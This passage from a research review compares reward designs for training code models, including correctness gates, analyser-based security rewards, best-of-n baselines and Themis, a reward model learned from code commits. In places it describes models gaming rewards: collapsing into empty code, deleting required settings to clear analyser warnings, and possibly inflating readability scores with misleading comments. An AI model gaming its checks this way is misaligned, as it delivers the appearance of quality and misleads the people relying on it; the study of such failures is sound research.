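Yao and colleagues did not try a gate, so their experiment can't show whether one would work better. The closest comparison is *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which studies speed rather than software design. The second term in its reward favours programs that run fast compared with human solutions to the same contest problem. The comparison is still useful because a program that doesn't have to work can easily be fast or clean.

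They trained Qwen 2.5 7B and CWM 32B, a larger code model from Meta, with several ways of combining the terms. In the runs below, a program counted as fast if it ranked among the fastest 30% of human solutions. The "single pass mark" rewards a program only if it is both correct and fast. Each cell gives the percentage of programs that were correct, then the percentage that were both correct and in the faster half of human solutions.

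| Reward | Qwen 2.5 7B | CWM 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 46.9 / 20.6 | 71.5 / 35.6 |
| Correctness plus speed | 35.8 / 25.4 | 68.3 / 49.9 |
| Speed gated by correctness | 47.6 / 29.8 | 70.4 / 48.2 |
| Single pass mark | 46.2 / 31.3 | 70.2 / 50.4 |
| Speed only | 0 / 0 | not run |

Adding the terms together lowered the smaller model's correctness by 11 points, far more than the roughly 2 points by which two such runs might differ by chance. Chambon and colleagues attribute this to the partial reward for fast but wrong programs. The gate avoided the loss and also produced more fast programs. For the larger model, adding the terms lowered correctness by only about 3 points, and the speed results were nearly as good as the best alternative's. A gate thus seems to matter most for weaker policies. This is consistent with the drop in the score of REAL's smallest model on SecCodePLT+, but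 not with its gain on APPS+.

Chambon and colleagues also tried a gate with a finely graded speed score. It produced fewer fast programs than a plain threshold (24.3% against 29.8% on the smaller model), probably because a threshold filters out some of the noise in the timings. This reason applies less to analysers, which return the same findings each time they run on the same program.

Requiring programs to be both correct and fast also had a drawback. Early in training, with all-or-nothing speed rewards, 40 to 50% of the smaller model's groups could contain only identical rewards. Chambon and colleagues responded by sampling more programs per task and using a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. For CWM 32B, however, the speed requirement reduced the share of batches that training had to skip by about 10%. That model often solved a task on every attempt, and the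 speed requirement made the rewards within those groups differ again.

### When every program is already clean

Even if the model doesn't exploit it, a security term in the reward can be useless because it gives every program the same score. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on contest problems with a reward of $0.6\,R_{\text{func}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{sec}}$. The security term, $R_{\text{sec}}$, came from Bandit, a tool that checks Python code for risky constructions. In the pilot evaluation, with 20 prompts per model, Bandit found no risky constructions in any program, so $R_{\text{sec}}$ was always 1.

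A term that adds 0.4 to every reward does not train the policy to prefer one program over another. If the programs in training were as clean as those in the evaluation, the model learned nothing from the security term. The evaluation could not have detected an improvement anyway, because the model already scored 100% before reinforcement learning.

Contest programs mostly read and print numbers, so they offer few opportunities for vulnerabilities that Bandit would detect. A clean report also doesn't show that a program works. In Sijwali and Saha's earlier benchmark of three larger models, StarCoder2-7B had the highest share of clean programs, 99.7%, but only 20.2% of its programs were valid Python and 1.3% passed all their tests.

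Their functional reward gave partial credit for valid syntax, for running without errors and for printing anything, to help a policy that almost never passes a test. A clean program that prints one irrelevant word therefore earns $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4$, or 0.76 out of 1. In the best run, the share of valid programs rose from 45% to 60%, but only one of the 20 programs passed any tests.

### Flaws that leave no pattern

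Some programs come out clean because the analyser has nothing to match. Consider a function that fetches a customer's invoice:

```python
def get_invoice(invoice_id):
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", (invoice_id,)
    ).fetchone()
```

The query is safe against SQL injection, and every line is ordinary. But if the website calls this function with a number from the address bar, any customer can read any other customer's invoices by changing the number. The flaw is a missing check, and *SPLASH* (2026), a paper on locating security flaws in generated code, explains that this kind of omission often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. The same function would be fine in an internal tool for accountants, who may see every invoice.

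REAL's flow analysis uses more context than a simple pattern rule because it can detect when data reaches the database without protection. REAL's list of 18 code weaknesses also includes missing authorisation. But somebody has to decide in advance which data is sensitive and what counts as protection, and the invoice function alone doesn't contain that information.

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) measured how much insecure code pattern rules miss. On SecEvalPlus, a set of Python tasks with separate security tests, between 62% and 87% of the working programs were insecure, depending on the model. Two common analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, flagged only 4.2 to 5.6% of those insecure programs, so even a model that removed every finding would leave more than 94% of them unchanged.

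The rules also flag some code that a task requires. In BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, each server has to accept connections from outside its container so that the tests can reach it. A Semgrep rule flags this setting. When Lunghi and colleagues passed the warning to models during code generation, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite an instruction in the prompt to put the task first. An additive reward built on the same rule would give credit for removing the setting, whereas a gate would give none because the application would fail its tests.

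Lunghi and colleagues studied analyser feedback given while a model writes code, not while it trains, but a reward from the same analysers would miss the same flaws. On tasks chosen because analysers flag them, feedback increased the share of programs that worked and triggered no alerts in all 12 comparisons. When an independent language model judged the programs, the share that worked and were secure rose significantly in only 2 comparisons. The two human experts who checked its judgments agreed with each other on 66% of programs, so security is hard to grade even for people.

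The choice of analyser also matters. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) compares three analysers. CodeQL rated nearly 100% of the programs as secure, while Bearer and Bandit gave lower figures. If CodeQL had been used as the reward, most of those programs would have earned the full reward, leaving the model little to learn from.

### A learned detector and an anchor

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, replaced the analyser with a reward model. They argue that analysers cover too few weaknesses, take too long to check thousands of programs per training step, and often need code that compiles. Their reward model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on vulnerable and repaired code. Given a program and a type of weakness, it predicts whether the weakness is present. Across four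 benchmarks, about 41% of its alarms were false, and it missed about 19% of the vulnerable programs. Its predictions are therefore noisy too, although its overall score was slightly better than GPT-4.1's.

Wu and colleagues designed their method, SecCoderX, in response to a failure they found in earlier work. SafeCoder fine-tunes models on secure code, and ProSec trains them on preferences between programs. Wu and colleagues tested both on two security benchmarks. The table below shows the averages for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and its last column weights each secure program by how well it works.

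| Method | Secure programs (%) | Functional score (%) | Secure and functional (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48 | 57 | 32 |
| ProSec | 48 | 37 | 21 |
| SafeCoder | 44 | 40 | 20 |
| SecCoderX | 54 | 56 | 36 |

Across three models, the earlier methods lowered the combined measure by 14 to 54% relative to the original model. On one of the two benchmarks, which has no functional tests, a language model judged whether the code worked. But REAL's experiments provide some independent support. On SafeSQL, the share of the 7B model's programs that passed the tests fell from 65% to 47% with SafeCoder, though it rose slightly on SecCodePLT+.

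Wu and colleagues had 24,000 generated training tasks and no tests for them, so they could not use a gate based on correctness. Instead they rewarded the policy for staying close to the program that the model had written before training. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

where $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for correct formatting and $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the reward model finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. The length term $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the new program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the old one, and falls to −2 for large deviations. The last term, $r_{\text{ast}}$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the structure of the two programs is, ignoring names.

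The product in the formula prevents the collapse into empty code. A secure program of similar length and identical structure earns 8, and an insecure one of similar length earns 2. An empty program counts as secure, but its length term is −2, so with no structural similarity it earns −3. The policy therefore earns more reward by leaving a vulnerability in place than by deleting the program.

When Wu and colleagues removed the structural term, the functional score fell by 5.6 points, while security rose by 2.0 and the combined measure by 0.5. The term protects function, but it also blocks some secure solutions that need a different structure. This is a serious drawback for design. If a policy replaced several copies of a calculation with one shared function and more than halved the program's length, its reward would be −3 or lower even if the result was secure and correct.

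## Do analyser rewards beat sampling more programs?

In the studies so far, researchers compared a model trained with a quality reward against the original model or against the same model trained another way. A developer who wants cleaner code could avoid the expense of training by asking the original model for several programs and keeping the one with the fewest analyser findings. If this produces equally clean code, the training is hard to justify.

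Kadam compared analyser rewards with sampling more programs in October 2026, alongside his review. Of the 628 studies he reviewed, only 70 measured any quality beyond the one their technique was meant to improve, including 15 of the 124 studies of training methods. Few studies gave the baseline as many model calls as the technique, so a reported gain could come from the extra calls.

These counts are approximate. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the studies and extracted the data, and Kadam, the only author, checked its decisions. A second person who repeated part of the work agreed with 91% of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 80% of those on full texts. Kadam could not obtain 687 of the 1,777 reports he looked for.

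### Best-of-n as a baseline

The sampling method is called best-of-n. The model writes $n$ programs for a task, and a filter removes those that fail the example tests printed in the task. A ranker then runs the analysers Pylint, Bandit and Safety on the rest and keeps the program with the lowest weighted total of findings, $W$:

$$\hat{y} = \underset{y_i \text{ passes the examples}}{\arg\min}\; W(y_i)$$

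The ranker never sees the hidden tests that decide whether the program counts as correct.

Best-of-n sampling is a fair baseline for an analyser reward because it uses the same information. Training makes programs with few findings more likely, while best-of-n sampling generates more programs to find one. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are both correct and free of findings. Four samples contain at least one such program with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%, and 16 samples with probability 81%. Training that raised the share from 10% to 34% would therefore, at best, make one sample as good as four from the original model. Training could do better if it taught the model to write programs it almost never writes now.

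By the same arithmetic, drawing more samples can make the chosen program less likely to be correct. Suppose 2% of the programs pass the examples, fail the hidden tests and have fewer analyser findings than any correct program. A single attempt returns one of them 2% of the time, best-of-4 about 8% and best-of-16 about 28%. Kadam saw signs of this in his experiment. With both Google models, best-of-n solved fewer HumanEval+ problems as it drew more samples.

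He tested ten techniques, including best-of-n, on four models with budgets of 1, 4, 8 and 16 calls per task. How well Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own program, appears to work depends on the baseline. With four calls, it left 0.9 to 4.1 fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines than a single attempt, but on every model it left 4.2 to 5.4 more than best-of-4, which used the same number of calls.

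Asking for good code did not help either. With one call, an instruction to write high-quality code raised issues per thousand lines by 4.0 to 7.1, depending on the model.

### What reinforcement learning added

Kadam used GRPO to train two of the four models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B, with a reward for passing the tests and having no analyser findings. The reward follows REAL in combining tests with analysis. He left out a quality-only version because the model REAL trained that way had collapsed into writing empty code. He used LoRA, which takes fewer resources than full fine-tuning because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

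The trained models also wrote four programs per task, and the same ranker chose among them. The difference between the last two columns below therefore comes from the training alone. Each cell gives the result for the 31B model, then the 26B model.

| Measure | One attempt | Best-of-4 | RL, then best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 26.5 / 28.9 | 19.2 / 20.7 | 12.9 / 14.0 |
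| Programs with a maintainability issue (%) | 82 / 83 | 74 / 73 | 63 / 61 |
| Programs with a security issue (%) | 45 / 49 | 36 / 38 | 28 / 29 |
| Cognitive complexity per function | 9.8 / 9.7 | 8.9 / 9.9 | 8.4 / 9.4 |
| Judge's score (1 to 5) | 3.74 / 3.96 | 4.48 / 4.27 | 4.51 / 4.44 |
| Working and secure, CWEval (%) | 49 / 47 | 55 / 50 | 56 / 53 |
| Working and secure, BaxBench (%) | 33 / 30 | 40 / 37 | 38 / 39 |
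| Correct, HumanEval+ (%) | 96.1 / 89.2 | 94.0 / 86.4 | 88.3 / 92.9 |
| Correct, new contests (%) | 27.7 / 23.0 | 29.1 / 24.1 | 28.1 / 22.8 |

Compared with a single attempt, the trained models had 13.59 and 14.93 fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines. Sampling and ranking alone account for 7.29 and 8.24 of that reduction, and training accounts for the remaining 6.30 and 6.69. The trained models had about a third fewer issues than best-of-4, and they kept their lead with 16 samples. However, on the benchmark in the second row, more than 60% of their programs had at least one maintainability issue, even though the reward was for having none.

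The first three rows are the least reliable evidence of better code, because the tools used in training also helped produce the counts. The counts come from SonarQube, which combines its own checks with reports from Pylint, Bandit and Safety, the tools the ranker is based on. REAL's evaluation has the same problem.

The ranker does not optimise the measures in the next four rows. Cognitive complexity resembles cyclomatic complexity but gives extra weight to nested code. The judge is Claude Opus 5.5, and its scores are corrected for its tendency to favour longer answers. CWEval and BaxBench run tests and attacks against each program and count it only if it passes the tests and resists the attacks. Training made a difference larger than the 95% margin of error in one of eight comparisons on these measures, raising the judge's score for the 26B model by 0.17 points. GPT-6.1 Sol, a second judge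 from another company, also preferred the trained version of one of the two models.

These results do not rule out other benefits from training. The margins of error on CWEval are 7 to 8 points, so a useful gain could have gone unnoticed. But the number of issues the analyser reported fell by a third, and any improvement in the other measures was much smaller.

Human ratings also show no clear difference between the trained models and best-of-4. Kadam rated 440 programs from all four models for readability and maintainability on a five-point scale, without knowing which technique had produced them. A colleague rated 383 of the same programs. On average, they scored the trained models' programs 0.07 points higher than best-of-4's, with a margin of error of about 0.26. If the sample was evenly spread, only about 20 programs came from the models trained with reinforcement learning.

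The two raters agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.63 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The colleague works at the same company but was not an author. Three more engineers from the company rated 114 of the programs and agreed slightly less with the first two, with a kappa of 0.57.

Training that lowered the issue count hardly changed Kadam's ratings, even though programs with fewer issues got better ratings across the whole sample (correlation −0.81). This may be because messy programs usually have many faults, only some of which an analyser can detect, and training mainly removes the detectable ones. The human sample is too small to confirm this.

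### The drop on HumanEval+

After training, the 31B model's score on HumanEval+ fell from 96.06% to 88.34%, well beyond the margin of error. The 26B model's score rose by 3.69 points, which was within its margin. Taken alone, the drop suggests that the 31B model's code became less correct as it became tidier.

Results on newer problems don't support that reading. Kadam also tested the model on programming contests held after 1 July 2026, long after its training data ends in January 2025. The model's score on these contests went from 27.68% to 28.11%. The margin of error is about 6 points, so a loss as large as the one on HumanEval+ should have been visible, though a smaller one could be hidden. On LiveCodeBench problems from February to April 2025, also too recent for the model to have seen, its score rose from 69.91% to 79.76%.

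Kadam offers two explanations for the drop. The model may have seen HumanEval+ problems in its original training, in which case fine-tuning could have disturbed memorised answers without making it worse at programming. Or the drop may be a ceiling effect, since a model that starts at 96% has more room to get worse than to improve. The contest results don't distinguish between these explanations, because no model came close to a perfect score.

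The reward may not have caused the drop in HumanEval+ scores. Kadam also trained the 31B model to imitate correct programs with no analyser findings, which gave a score of 87.38%, and separately to prefer the cleaner of two correct programs, which gave 85.47%. Both scores are slightly lower than with reinforcement learning. All three methods used tests and analysers to define a good program, so the experiment doesn't show whether the drop came from that definition or from fine-tuning in general.

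The experiment was also limited to one reward, one kind of fine-tuning and two models from the same family. The maintainability tasks mostly concern single functions, and their prompts already named the quality that the benchmark measured. Kadam scored maintainability on all programs, including those that did not work, so a short, broken program could score well. He also tested the trained models on DeepSWE, a set of long tasks in real repositories, but measured only correctness. The 31B model solved 15.5% of the tasks before training and 13.7% after, a difference within the margin of error. These evaluations did not test whether an analyser reward can improve architectural quality.

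### Feeding the findings back

An analyser can also guide revisions without training. In Kadam's version, the model writes a program, receives up to three findings, with security problems first, and revises the code. The loop keeps the revision only if it still passes the example tests and has fewer findings. It repeats until the budget runs out or there is nothing left to fix.

The loop removed more findings than reinforcement learning did. With up to four calls, it left 10.2 maintainability issues per thousand lines on the 31B model and 10.8 on the 26B model, compared with 12.9 and 14.0 for the trained models. Across all four models, programs from the loop had 7.5 to 10.5 fewer issues per thousand lines than programs from best-of-4, and the share with a reported security problem was 17 to 22 percentage points lower.

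But on all four models, the judge scored the loop's programs 0.17 to 0.54 points below those from best-of-4, which uses its four calls for separate attempts. The second judge also scored them lower on three of the four models. Human raters scored them slightly lower too, but that difference was within the margin of error. The loop's programs did score above a single attempt on three models, so the revisions didn't simply make the code worse. On CWEval and BaxBench, the difference between the loop and best-of-4 was within the margin of error for every model.

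The example tests did not fully prevent a loss of correctness either. On HumanEval+, the loop scored about 8 points below best-of-4 with both Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B. As with the trained models, this loss did not appear on the new contests.

In an earlier user study that Kadam cites, developers reviewing the output of a system called CORE rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL's checks. An analyser flags a line that breaks a rule, and there may be several ways to remove the warning, only some of which fix the underlying problem.

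Reinforcement learning looks safer than the loop because the judge's score did not fall. A team whose release process blocks any code with analyser findings may still prefer the loop, which removes more findings and needs no training. Neither result is evidence that the code will be easier to change.

### Sixty-six techniques on one model

Kadam then compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. He chose them based on their citations and the size of their reported gains, so the selection favours techniques that looked promising. He could check his versions of 52 techniques against published numbers, and 48 came within 5%.

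Compared with a single attempt, 51 of the 66 techniques improved everything they were meant to improve, at least slightly. They did much less well against best-of-n, which used an average of 4.19 calls per task. On the main measure of what each technique targeted, only CodeChain, which has a model revise its own code, beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error. Another 22 techniques were worse by more than the margin, and the remaining 43 were within it. Chance alone would produce about two such wins in 66 comparisons, so CodeChain's result is weak evidence.

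Ten of the 66 were training methods, including SecCoderX. Nearly all of them used a single call per task, so comparing them with best-of-n at four calls hides their main advantage, which is that the developer pays for training once and benefits on every call. But even when Kadam reduced the baseline to two calls, only three of the ten scored higher on all their target measures, and none did against the four-call version. These counts ignore margins of error and leave out the training itself, which took several hours to a few days per run. A developer with enough traffic might still save money by training, but the code would be similar to what best-of-n produces.

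The security techniques again did better on detector warnings than on tests. Of the 29 techniques, 23 produced code with fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than best-of-n did, but only 6 produced a higher share of programs that were both working and secure on CWEval. A developer relying on the detector alone would have adopted many techniques with no measured advantage over best-of-n in producing secure, working code.

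### Does quality come with capability?

A more basic objection to quality rewards is that better models may write better code without them. Kadam gave 13 current models one attempt at each task. The more contest problems a model solved, the fewer maintainability issues its code had, with a correlation of −0.96, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. Contest results also correlated at 0.90 with the judge's score, 0.95 with CWEval and 0.97 with BaxBench. Speed was the exception, with a correlation of only 0.22 on the most reliable measure. If capability itself improves quality, developers could concentrate on correctness and expect maintainability and security to improve as a result.

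The size of the differences makes this less convincing for maintainability. Claude Opus 5.5 solved the most contest problems (70%) and had 21.4 issues per thousand lines, while gpt-oss-120b solved the fewest (22%) and had 29.2 issues per thousand lines. Best-of-4 sampling reduced each Gemma model's issue rate by an amount similar to this difference of about 8, without changing the model's weights. With four attempts and a ranker, Gemma 4 31B had fewer issues per thousand lines than Opus had with one attempt.

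Capability mattered much more for security as measured by tests. Opus wrote working, secure code on 75% of CWEval tasks in a single attempt. Gemma 4 31B did so on 55% with best-of-4, and on 56% when reinforcement learning was added. An analyser could choose a tidier program from Gemma's attempts, but this did little to make up for the model's lower capability.

A correlation across models also can't show why the stronger ones write cleaner code. The models differ in size, training data and developer, and their developers may have trained them for quality as well as correctness. Kadam's survey of published model results shows that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report scores on FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades code against a quality rubric. These reports prove only that the developers measure quality, but they make it risky to assume that cleaner code is a by-product of greater capability.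 Testing that assumption would require training the same model with and without a quality reward and comparing the results as its capability grows.

A high correlation also doesn't show how good the best models are. Suppose three models write working code on 50%, 60% and 70% of tasks, and secure code on 10%, 20% and 30%. The two rates correlate perfectly, but each model's rate for secure code is 40 percentage points lower than its rate for working code.

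Kadam's results on SusVibes are similar. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, builds each task from a feature that a human developer once implemented insecurely and later fixed. The request describes the feature as an ordinary user would, without mentioning the security risk. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and another checks whether it resists the attack that the fix was meant to stop.

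Models that solved more DeepSWE tasks also tended to score higher on security in SusVibes, with a correlation of 0.97. But every leading model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points lower on the security tests than on the functional tests. The gap was about 45 points in an older result that Kadam cites, where an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet got the feature working on 57% of tasks and made it secure on 11.8%. The older result may have used different agent software, so the figures don't measure progress precisely, but they give little reason to expect the gap to close by itself.

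The capability argument is stronger for maintainability. On FrontierCode, the quality criteria lowered the same models' scores by only 1 to 8 points. Users also notice untidy code sooner than a missing security check, so developers may have more reason to correct it, though Kadam's data cannot test this.

Targeted training can make generated code more secure still. *SecureVibe* (2026) reports that agents whose working code was insecure were less than half as likely to have planned and tested effectively for hidden security risks. *SecureVibe* therefore trained models on planning and testing as well as writing code. The share of secure solutions rose by 11.5 points over the baseline on SusVibes and by 6.9 on BaxBench.

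On SusVibes, the share of working solutions rose even more, by 13.6 points, so the gap between working and secure code did not shrink. Part of the security gain may simply reflect better programming. In the study, security hints were especially useful when a model was too weak to learn from results alone. A gated reward has the same problem on tasks that the policy rarely solves.

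## Learning quality preferences from code commits

Most of the quality rewards so far came from rules that somebody wrote in advance. Developers also express opinions about code whenever they rewrite something that already works. Version-control systems store each such change as a commit, which contains the old code, the new code and a short message. One commit might turn the first of these functions into the second:

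```python
# Before
def total(order):
    return sum(line.price * line.count for line in order) * 1.0825

# After
SALES_TAX = 0.0825

def total(order):
    subtotal = sum(line.price * line.count for line in order)
    return subtotal * (1 + SALES_TAX)
```

When code passes the same tests before and after a commit, the developer still evidently preferred the second version. A reward model can learn from many thousands of such pairs without anyone writing a rule for each kind of improvement.

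### From pairs to scores

A reward model reads a request and a program and outputs one number, $r$. Its training data does not contain correct values for this number, only pairs of programs with a preferred and a rejected member. The usual way to learn from such pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

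Equal scores give a 50% predicted preference for $A$. A difference of 1.0 gives 73%, 2.0 gives 88%, and 3.0 gives 95%.

Training lowers the loss $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gives the developer's choice. Suppose the model scores the new version of `total` at 1.4 and the old one at 0.4. Then $P$ is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, $P$ would be 27%, the loss would be 1.31, and the gradient on each score would be almost three times as large.

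This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change its predictions. That suits GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean anyway. Combining such a score with a test reward takes more care, because the formula doesn't limit how large the score can be. Without a gate, a broken program with a high enough quality score could earn a higher total reward than a working one, even if quality had a small weight.

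A pair also doesn't show how much better the preferred program is. The model can learn this only from how consistently developers choose. If 80% of them make a certain change and 20% make the reverse change, the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. If developers are evenly split, it is lowest when the scores are equal. Random disagreement therefore cancels out, but a habit that most developers share raises the score whether or not it makes code better.

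### How Themis turns commits into pairs

In CodeUltraFeedback, a 2024 dataset of coding preferences, a language model acted as the judge, so a model trained on it mostly learns that judge's taste. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, looked for the preferences of developers instead. They collected changes from GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, in five steps:

1. They gathered about 28 million commits that change a single file in an openly licensed project, leaving out those with messages such as "wip" or "stuff".
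2. For each quality criterion, they searched the messages for telling phrases, such as "dead code" or "reduce nest" for readability. With the results they trained small classifiers to find more commits of the same kind.
3. They kept commits that belonged to a merged pull request, meaning a proposed change that the project accepted, and that nobody later reverted. The project needed at least 15 stars, 5 contributors and 10 reported issues.
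4. Several language models read both versions and rated from 1 to 5 how much the change improved the criterion and how specific it was to that criterion. The instructions warned them that the commit message might be wrong. Paul and colleagues dropped changes with several purposes or no clear one.
5. A language model wrote a request that could plausibly have led a developer to either version, in the style of a course assignment, a search query or a question on a programming forum.

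The new version then became the preferred program and the old one the rejected program. The five criteria are functional correctness, speed, memory use, security, and combined readability and maintainability. The eight languages are C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby.

This process supplied 126,586 of the roughly 354,000 training pairs (about 36%). The others came from sources such as code-search data, contest solutions that run at different speeds, artificial security fixes, and programs into which a language model had inserted bugs. Paul and colleagues first trained six reward models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on about 110,000 mostly general preferences, for example about how helpful an answer is. They then trained the models on all the pairs.

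The models also take as input a text that names the criterion to score by, so one model can give the same program a high score for security and a low one for readability. The text for readability and maintainability specifies descriptive names, consistent formatting, modular code, and comments where necessary. In training, 65% of the examples included a text for a single criterion, 20% included one covering all the criteria, and 15% had none.

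The training loss adds two terms to Bradley-Terry. With $r_c$ and $r_r$ the scores of the preferred and the rejected program, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln P - \lambda \ln p(y_c) + \mu\,(r_c + r_r)^2$$

Here $p(y_c)$ is the probability that the model would write the preferred program, so the second term preserves the model's ability to write code while it learns to score code. The last term keeps scores close to zero. In the paper, this term has the opposite sign, which would encourage extreme scores. The sign is probably a mistake, since the text describes the term as limiting the size of the scores.

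### Accuracy on the benchmark

Paul and colleagues also built a benchmark of 8,866 pairs, partly from existing datasets and partly from commits. The benchmark's commits date from June 2019 to January 2021 and come from different projects than the training commits, which are all from before March 2019. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the preferred program the higher score, so random guessing would get about half the pairs right. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of some of the models they tested.

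| Reward model | Parameters | Correctness | Readability and maintainability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron | 70B | 89 | 66 | 73 |
| Athene-RM | 70B | 88 | 75 | 78 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 8B | 87 | 75 | 75 |
| AceCodeRM | 32B | 74 | 46 | 50 |
| Themis | 0.6B | 77 | 79 | 88 |
| Themis | 8B | 92 | 86 | 93 |
| Themis | 32B | 94 | 88 | 95 |

Every existing model in the table was much better at judging correctness than readability. AceCodeRM, which learned from test results, did no better on readability than guessing. But the best existing models chose the more readable program in three-quarters of pairs without special training, so Paul and colleagues are too harsh on them in concluding that current reward models are largely unusable for anything beyond correctness. Even so, the smallest Themis model beat the best existing models on readability with less than a hundredth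 of Athene-RM's parameters.

The readability score combines very different results from two sets of pairs. Of the 1,499 pairs, 1,371 are mined commits and 128 come from NoFunEval, an older benchmark of maintainability fixes confirmed by the analyser CodeQL.

| Reward model | Mined commits (%) | NoFunEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM 70B | 77 | 54 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 77 | 55 |
| Themis 0.6B | 80 | 66 |
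| Themis 8B | 88 | 61 |
| Themis 32B | 90 | 59 |

On the NoFunEval pairs, the largest Themis model was right 59% of the time, with a margin of error of 8 to 9 points, so it may be hardly better than guessing. Larger models did better on the mined commits but not on NoFunEval.

The NoFunEval pairs could be harder, for instance if the fix changes one line in a long file. Kadam also cautions that NoFunEval measures agreement with a reference solution rather than quality itself. But Themis may have learned to prefer the kind of code its own selection process tends to pick. The mined test pairs were produced using the same search phrases, the same kind of rating by language models and the same invented requests as the training pairs. Taking the test pairs from different projects and later dates prevents memorisation, but the test still depends on the same process.

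The results for correctness show a similar pattern. On RunBugRun, a set of repaired contest programs, the largest Themis model scored 92% and Nemotron 88%. On bug fixes mined from commits, the scores were 93% and 76%. Some of this gap surely reflects real skill at judging ordinary project code, which models do not learn from contest data. Readability pairs chosen and labelled by hand would help separate that skill from familiarity with the process.

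### One criterion or five

A model that learns five criteria at once could confuse them, for example by treating every added security check as clutter. Paul and colleagues tested for this by retraining the 8B model in several ways. The figures are again accuracy percentages.

| Version of the 8B model | Correctness | Readability and maintainability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 92 | 86 | 93 |
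| No text naming the criterion | 91 | 82 | 92 |
| Separate models for each criterion, merged | 84 | 62 | 78 |
| Correctness pairs only | 90 | 62 | 76 |
| Readability pairs only | 77 | 71 | 68 |
| Security pairs only | 79 | 59 | 87 |

Naming the criterion raised readability accuracy by 4 points and changed the other two columns by about 1 point. But the text has to name the right criterion. When the fully trained model received a text listing all the criteria at once, its readability accuracy fell to 83%, close to that of the version that had never seen such texts.

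Merging separately trained models by combining their internal weights into one model worked badly. Paul and colleagues suspect the Bradley-Terry formula is the cause. It depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so each model can end up with its own scale, and the scales don't match.

The version trained only on correctness chose the more readable program in 62% of pairs, better than guessing but worse than 12 of the 18 existing models of similar size. Learning to spot bugs thus teaches a model something about readable code, but less than general training on human preferences does.

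The version trained only on readability pairs reached 71% on readability, while full training reached 86%. The version trained only on correctness pairs scored just 1 point below full training on correctness. The larger gap for readability may mean that there were too few readability pairs to learn from, or that readability depends on a broader understanding of code that the other pairs provide.

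The full model may instead have learned to recognise edited code in general, since the edited version wins in every mined pair. The correctness version's 62% result is evidence against this, though not proof, because such a shortcut should have carried over from bug fixes to readability changes.

A reward model also has to be hard to fool, because a policy in training will find programs that the reward model overrates. Paul and colleagues tested this with pairs of correct and incorrect programs, modified with tricks known to fool judges. The 32B model chose the correct program in 81 to 83% of pairs, depending on the language, and the 8B model in 72 to 75%. Athene-RM, the strongest existing model overall on their benchmark, did so in 52 to 54%.

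This test covered only correctness. Nobody has published a similar figure for Themis's readability scores, which a policy could plausibly raise without making the code easier to read, for example by adding a confident-sounding comment to a tangled function or giving a variable an impressive but misleading name.

### What a commit reveals

Treating the new version as the better one assumes that developers improve code when they change it, but sometimes they make it worse or replace one acceptable style with another. Paul and colleagues guard against this by requiring a merged pull request, excluding reverted changes and using ratings from several language models. But a merge is fairly weak evidence of quality. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged. Maintainers also merge a pull request as a whole, and it may contain a clumsy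 commit alongside good ones.

The ratings by language models are a stronger filter, but they change what the labels mean. A pair is kept only if a developer made the change and the models rated it an improvement, so a change that was good for reasons the models missed is dropped. Themis therefore learns from cases where developers and language models agree. Its benchmark covers the same kind of cases, so the results are weak evidence of how it performs where a good developer and a language model would disagree.

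Commits also rarely record the reason for a change. Suppose a developer splits a payment function in two because the shop will add a second payment provider next month, and writes the commit message "refactor payment code". A reward model trained to score the split version higher may learn to prefer splitting such functions. In a shop that will only ever have one provider, the split only adds another function for the next developer to read.

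Paul and colleagues discard commits with vague messages or several purposes, so the training data at least identifies the criterion each change was meant to serve. It doesn't include the circumstances that made the change a good idea. The request doesn't contain them either, because a language model wrote it afterwards to fit both versions of the code. Reviewers' discussion of a change might contain the reasons, but Themis's training pairs consist only of a request and two programs.

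The restriction to single-file commits matters most for architectural quality. Paul and colleagues chose these commits because a small change with one purpose gives a cleaner label, and they argue that clean labels also make reward hacking harder. But single-file commits don't show the model how modules depend on one another. Their search phrases for readability include "circular dependency", "reduce coupling" and "shotgun surgery", which describes a design where every small change requires edits in many places. Fixing these problems usually means changing many files, so the dataset excludes most of the real repairs.

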